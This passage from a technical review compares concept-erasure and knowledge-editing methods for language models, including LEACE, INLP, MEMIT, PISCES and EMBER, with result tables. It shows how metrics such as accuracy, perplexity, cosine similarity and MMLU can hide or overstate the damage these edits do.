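With restored labels, mean projection and LEACE differ by at most 0.2 points for every property, as expected when a linear classifier is retrained on two projections with the same kernel. INLP's disadvantage against LEACE shrinks from 78 points to 10 for grammatical relations, and from 17 points to almost nothing for coarse part of speech. Labels and a new output layer could therefore recover most of the accuracy that the existing model lost under INLP. The three methods would seem similarly harmful from the last column alone.

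### Rank and cosine beside the output

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured the geometry of the edited vectors. The next table gives the cosine similarity between each original vector and its edited version, averaged over the test set. This differs from the word-similarity test, which compares different words with each other.

| Erased property | Edit | Fall in rank | Cosine with original | KL |
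|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | INLP | 629 | 0.31 | 7.97 |
| Relations | Mean projection | 12 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Relations | LEACE | 31 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 617 | 0.37 | 6.08 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 16 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 34 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 198 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | −17 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
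| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 9 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

The negative number means the measured rank rose by 17. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest the projection removed noise, but a projection can't increase the true rank of a set of vectors. The rise more likely comes from the software, which counts a direction only if the vectors vary along it by more than a threshold proportional to the variation along the strongest direction. Deleting a very strong direction lowers the threshold, so more weak directions count. The smaller rank figures are therefore only approximate.

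INLP has the lowest cosine and the highest KL divergence for every property, so it changes both the geometry and the output the most. The two measures are less consistent for smaller differences. Across the three LEACE edits, KL divergence increases with cosine, so the edit that changes the geometry least (cosine 0.95) changes the output most. This reversal disappears when BERT can't see the target word.

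Coarse part of speech is an even clearer example. Judged by this cosine, INLP's 240 projections were about as severe as 240 random ones (0.80 against 0.83), but INLP's KL divergence was four times as high (1.99 against 0.47) and its accuracy was 17 points lower.

A classifier trained to predict the erased property doesn't reveal the damage either. For grammatical relations, its accuracy fell from about 75% to 9.7% after INLP and 14.3% after LEACE, close to the 11.4% expected from always guessing the most common relation. Both methods passed this check, although one left BERT able to name 87% of words and the other only 9%.

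### Erasing part of speech at every layer

Amnesic probing edits one layer, so later layers may be able to reconstruct the erased property from neighbouring words. *LEACE* erased part of speech from every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. Unlike BERT, these models predict the next token, so the results are more relevant to current language models.

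| Edit | Loss across the seven models | Increase over no edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.90 | – |
| Random erasure | 0.62–0.99 | 0.00–0.09 |
| LEACE | 1.73–3.57 | 1.04–2.93 |
| SAL | 3.16–4.69 | 2.54–4.07 |

The losses before the edit are low enough to suggest that the unit is bits per byte. On that scale, LEACE's effect is severe, more than doubling the loss in every model and multiplying it by more than five in two of them. Random erasure had almost no effect, so deleting that many directions isn't harmful in itself.

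The experiment can't show how much of the increase is damage, because all text contains parts of speech, so there is no neutral text on which the loss should stay the same. Comparing LEACE with SAL is easier to interpret because both are meant to remove the same information. SAL's loss was higher than LEACE's in every model, by 0.60 to 1.51, and this difference is a reasonable estimate of avoidable damage.

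At the first edited layer, the two erasers can have the same kernel. When they do, an unregularised linear classifier retrained on each eraser's output would generally perform equally well on both. The comparison of the scrubbed models relies on loss and does not include a control-task classifier.

### When accuracy and perplexity disagree

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) suppressed a concept in Gemma-2-2B, then measured perplexity and accuracy on labelled tasks. They edited the model's hidden states either directly or through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set.

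They compared five ways to suppress a concept. Full masking, the bluntest, zeroes every coordinate or feature that responds strongly to the concept. Their own method, APP, estimates the probability π that an activation came from the target concept rather than another concept, then multiplies the activation by 1 − π, so values typical of the target shrink the most. Range masking zeroes an activation only if it lies within the concept's usual range, and adaptive dampening shrinks it according to its distance from the concept's mean. AURA, an older method, shrinks each selected coordinate or feature by a fixed factor.

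The selectivity score is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts in the same dataset, which serve as control tasks. The table shows two of the ten comparisons for the original hidden states and the main autoencoder. AG News has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 classes.

| Method | AG News, autoencoder: selectivity | Rise in perplexity | DBpedia, hidden states: selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
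|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.601 | 0.23 | 0.113 | 0.08 |
| AURA | 0.577 | 0.59 | 0.092 | 2.79 |
| Range masking | 0.587 | 0.54 | 0.168 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive dampening | 0.592 | 0.36 | 0.120 | 0.39 |
| Full masking | 0.602 | 4.76 | 0.169 | 10.92 |

Full masking had the best selectivity in both cases, though only narrowly, and raised perplexity by far the most. On AG News, APP was almost exactly as selective but raised perplexity only about a twentieth as much. Across all 25 combinations of dataset and representation, APP always had the smallest rise in perplexity, while AURA had the best selectivity most often (14 times). Choosing a method by selectivity would therefore often give a different result from choosing by perplexity.

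Accuracy does not measure how confident a model is in its predictions. When Fereidouni and colleagues computed the selectivity score from the probability of the predicted label, APP and full masking no longer tied on AG News. APP scored 0.442 and full masking scored 0.006. A score near zero means that confidence fell about equally for the target and the other topics, or barely fell for either. This differs considerably from the accuracy results for full masking, which did show a selective drop.

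A rise of 4.76 in perplexity increases the loss by 0.39 nats if perplexity was 10 before the edit, but by only 0.21 nats if it was 20. None of the five methods is a random control, so the results don't show how much perplexity would rise after suppressing arbitrary features of the same strength. Some of the rise may be the expected effect of losing a useful concept. Comparisons between methods that suppress the same concept are more reliable.

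### Pairing sentences through shared noise

Perplexity measures a model's predictions on a fixed text. Comparing the text a model writes before and after an edit requires controlling for the randomness of sampling, since even an unedited model would write a different sentence the second time. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by using the same random numbers for the original and edited models.

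Their method relies on a known way to sample from a softmax distribution. At position t, one draws a random number u_t(v) for every token v from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit ℓ_t(v) and picks the token with the highest sum:

original token = argmax_v [ℓ_t(v) + u_t(v)].

This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The edited model then uses its own logits ℓ′_t(v) with the same random numbers:

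edited token = argmax_v [ℓ′_t(v) + u_t(v)].

Suppose "he" has a logit of 2 and "she" a logit of 0, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.5. The sums are 2.3 and 1.5, so the model writes "he". If an edit lowers the logit of "he" to 1, the sum for "he" falls to 1.3 and the model writes "she". An edit that changes no logits reproduces the original sentence word for word, so every difference is due to the edit. For text the model has already written, the method draws random numbers that would have led the original model to write that text, then reuses them in the edited model.

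Ravfogel and colleagues did not test concept erasure. They tested three other kinds of edit on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b:

- MEMIT, a method that changes a stored fact by adjusting the weights. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved the koalas' habitat from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering, which shifts hidden states to make the model more truthful, or to make its vectors for men's biographies resemble those for women's.
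- Instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of following instructions.

For each edit, the researchers took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model add up to 25 tokens. They then generated each sentence's counterpart from the edited model and measured the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, as a share of the length. The prompts had little to do with the Louvre, koalas or the other targets, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all the sentences unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed the sentences more.

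These distances measure how much the text changed, but not whether it got worse. After instruction tuning, one twin corrected a factual error, and another replaced a false statement about a person with a different false one. The distance also depends on how early the twins diverge, since one changed word can lead to others.

On related prompts, the edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome only some of the time, and it also changed other details. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and the rest still mentioned Paris. In one pair of original and edited texts, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and a pope replaced the original founder. Some of these changes may follow from the new location, since a museum in Rome would have a different history, but the edit was supposed to change only the location. Ravfogel and colleagues judged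 these edits from the paired texts, without retrained-classifier or word-similarity scores for comparison.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

MEMIT does much worse when the goal is to remove everything a model knows about a topic. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) compared MEMIT with four other methods on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. Removing all knowledge of a topic is a broader goal than making an attribute unreadable from hidden states, and all five methods change the model's weights instead of projecting those states.

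Their own method, PISCES, uses sparse autoencoders to split stored weight vectors into features. It multiplies each feature by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes, then selects the features that mostly promote words related to the concept. PISCES gives these features negative values in the weight vectors that contain them most strongly.

To measure damage, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked the edited model questions about topics similar to the erased one, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. They also tested it on MMLU and had another language model judge its answers to everyday instructions from AlpacaEval. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2b-it as percentages of the unedited model's scores.

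| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 |

After erasure with ELM, the model followed instructions as well as before but lost almost half of its score on similar topics. AlpacaEval alone would not have detected this damage, and MMLU would have shown only a modest decline. PISCES did less damage, lowering scores by 16% on similar topics and 3% on MMLU. Damage from removing a topic is evidently concentrated in similar topics, so it has little effect on scores on broad benchmarks.

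Percentages of the original score can also understate damage. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports an MMLU score of 54.2% for the same Gemma model. If the unedited score was about the same here, MEMIT's 56.9% of the original score would mean answering about 31% of questions correctly. Guessing would get 25%, so the model would have kept about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

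Some of the damage from PISCES may be unrelated to the erased concept. A sparse autoencoder can't reconstruct a vector perfectly, so every edited weight vector picks up a small random error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model's MMLU scores tended to be lower after erasing concepts with more selected features (a correlation of −0.64 across the eleven concepts). Passing the same weight vectors through the autoencoder without changing any features would give a baseline for this error.

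The main checks did not include a retrained classifier, but the edited models were retrained on text about the erased concept, after passages containing answers to the test questions had been removed. On Llama-3.1-8b-it, RMU had reduced accuracy on the concept to 8.3% of its original level. Retraining restored it to 93.2%, compared with 65.4% for PISCES. Most of the knowledge that seemed to be gone from the RMU model's output was therefore still easy to recover. This is the reverse of the INLP result in BERT, where a new output layer concealed damage that the existing one revealed.

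### Recognising an answer and producing one

Measured damage also depends on the question format. Suslik and colleagues tested CRISP, which trains a model to suppress autoencoder features linked to a concept. Gemma's accuracy on topics similar to the erased concept fell from 89.2% to 70.9% when it chose from four options, and from 81.9% to 41.9% when it had to write the answer itself. Its score on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.6 points, and its AlpacaEval score did not fall. Multiple-choice questions only require the model to recognise the right answer, so they may underestimate damage to the text it writes.

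Suslik and colleagues' own method, EMBER, edits the input embeddings of tokens related to the concept. It splits the embeddings into shared directions and subtracts those associated with the concept. One baseline adds random noise to the same embeddings, scaled to the size of EMBER's change to each token. This is close to the equal-sized random displacement recommended earlier, although they tuned the noise strength separately.

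| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple choice | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| Random noise | 76.9% | 90.6% | 64.6% |
| EMBER | 45.8% | 85.4% | 63.6% |

The noise had little effect, so the size of the change alone does not seem to have caused the erasure or most of the damage to similar topics. The directions that EMBER removed probably also carry knowledge about related topics.

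Suslik and colleagues looked for more local damage by writing prompts that used the edited tokens in unrelated contexts. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama by combining EMBER with an edit to other weights, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie. Tokens more specific to the concept were more likely to cause incoherent answers, even after edits that did not change the embeddings. EMBER edited at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama, about 0.14% of the vocabulary, so a general set of instructions will contain few of them. The model's average AlpacaEval score can therefore stay high even if it fails badly whenever one of these tokens appears.

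EMBER doesn't edit the unembedding matrix because, in early experiments, even small changes to it severely degraded the generated text. Gemma uses the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding. A SimLex score computed from the cosines between this matrix's rows would change by the same amount whether an edit was applied to the input embeddings or to the unembedding, so it couldn't show that the unembedding edit is far more harmful.
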